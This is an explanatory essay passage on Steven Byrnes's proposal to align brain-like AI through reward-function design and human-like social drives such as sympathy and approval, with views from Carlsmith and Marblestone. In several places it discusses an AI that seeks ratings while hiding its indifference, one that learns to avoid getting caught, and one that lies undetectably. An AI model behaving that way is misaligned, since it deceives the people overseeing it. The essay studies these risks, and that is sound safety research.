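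The brain's steering subsystem receives some information, such as signals about pain, blood sugar and body temperature, independently of the cortex, the learner it supervises. People overseeing an AI might depend much more on the AI's own reports, for instance if it runs a computer network too complex for them to follow. But AI developers can record everything that happens inside the learner and choose everything it sees, and the hypothalamus can do neither. Whether this makes up for having less independent information depends on how quickly researchers learn to interpret what they record.

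The fifth difference is that the steering subsystem had no stated goal, so anyone who calls its results a success is choosing the standard after seeing the results. Belrose's anthropologist partly avoids this problem by predicting that motives already present will persist, but that is easier than choosing a motive and producing it. The method might also fail with an AI, because a chatbot that cares about people and one that cares only about its ratings could behave identically throughout training. An anthropologist studying their behaviour would then describe both in the same way.

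Finally, as a reader pointed out to Byrnes in 2020, the steering subsystem shaped the people who judge its work. People thinking about their own brains side with the learner and want its present goals to survive, whereas people building an AI are the supervisor and want their own goals to win. A person who finds human motives satisfactory is therefore like an AI that approves of its own training, and an AI with terrible motives might approve of those motives just as much.

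The same bias may affect what people expect of AI. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes writes that people find it natural for others to be kind and accept correction, and find it strange to treat people as objects to exploit. He connects these intuitions with an innate drive for other people's approval, which an AI would have only if its developers built it in.

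### Designing a reward function

Byrnes responds by proposing that researchers study reward functions directly. In *We need a field of reward function design* (2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will typically spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how a program can get more of it. He sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers who connect the brain with AI study how the cortex and neighbouring areas learn from rewards, but almost none study the hypothalamus and brainstem circuits that determine what is rewarding.

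One of Byrnes's examples shows why reward functions are hard to design. Punishing an AI for misbehaving is the same reward function as punishing it for getting caught, because only detected misbehaviour can be punished. Yet the first seems like a good idea and the second a bad one. Byrnes doesn't claim that a good reward function exists, and thinks it would be valuable to learn that none does.

His most detailed proposal so far is in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026. It assumes someone has already built a brain-like AI with no concern for people and has asked him what code to write instead. He starts from two drives he believes people have. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward does the same when the friend is thinking about them, and over time it develops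 into pride, a self-image and a wish to live up to social norms. He would leave out the matching drives towards enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very capable AI, which might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin if it cared only about their pleasure. Byrnes hopes the second drive would prevent this, because an AI that took pride in respecting people's wishes would not want to treat them this way. A strong enough sympathy drive would still overwhelm everything else, and a very weak one would do nothing. He thinks there must be workable settings in between, but doesn't know what they are.

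Byrnes also doubts whether human decency would survive a great difference in power, and he argues both sides. The pessimist's case is that people are honest partly because they can imagine getting caught, and a superhuman AI could find lies with no conceivable chance of that. The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't much mind, and readily says true things that annoy people. This suggests that he cares about being honest, not only about seeming honest. The optimist also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. This example is weak evidence because Lee is one politician, picked because he turned out well, and he still depended on millions of other people. Byrnes concludes that some motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that this wouldn't happen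 automatically.

Byrnes has the most hope for one motive, a love of understanding. A person who hates being confused tends to admire people who explain things clearly, and may come to take pride in being honest and clear too. He recognises this pattern in himself. He would like to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" of an AI that studies the dangers of more advanced AI and tells people what it finds, whether or not they want to hear it. This is his favourite plan, but he says that he hates it and expects it to fail, and that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

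Any such plan faces an unsolved dilemma. Suppose developers label examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, and the AI learns its feelings about honesty from the labels. If the developers keep training it with new labels, it will eventually reach situations they don't understand, and some of the labels will be wrong. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will continue to change, and what it learned about honesty may no longer mean the same thing. A chick has a simple version of this problem. A polecat can mislead it while it still responds to the innate detector, but once the detector loses influence, nothing corrects a mistaken idea of its mother.

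The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that safety requires motives so close to human ones. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he criticises a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He aims to control AI systems' motives and options well enough to use their labour, which is a less demanding goal than trusting them to decide the future. If this is enough, developers may not need to discover how the brain produces compassion. Byrnes's plan would also use an AI as an adviser, but he thinks the adviser must sincerely care about the truth, because people can't reliably tell a correct alignment plan from a persuasive wrong one.

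In Asterisk, Adam Marblestone proposes that researchers start by comparing the steering circuits of related animal species with different social instincts, to work out which innate signals an animal needs before it can learn something like friendliness. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has done some of the groundwork by identifying circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mice meet again.

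Songbirds show how a reward signal can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song than expected. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal, so it performs the song without changing it. The bird's genes can't contain the tutor's song, but they could supply a rule that rewards the bird for matching whatever song it has memorised. A developer might want a similar rule that rewards an AI for serving people's wishes without listing those wishes in advance. The AI would still have to learn the wishes correctly, much as the bird needs a good tutor.

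Marblestone also discusses a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, that maternal instinct is a reason for optimism, because it lets a baby control a much more intelligent and powerful mother. A baby and its mother resemble people and superhuman AI more closely than the hypothalamus and cortex do, because the mother is a separate creature who could walk away. But evolution gave the mother this instinct long before the baby needed it, and the baby only has to cry to trigger it. People would have to build the instinct into an AI before they came to depend on it.

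This research may take longer than the time available. Marblestone thinks his programme would need very large brain-mapping projects and would probably take more than a few years to produce results. Byrnes is planning for a scenario in which other groups catch up with the first brain-like AI within a year or two at most, and perhaps within months. Marblestone also warns that even a perfect account of how the human brain is steered might not apply to a superintelligence.
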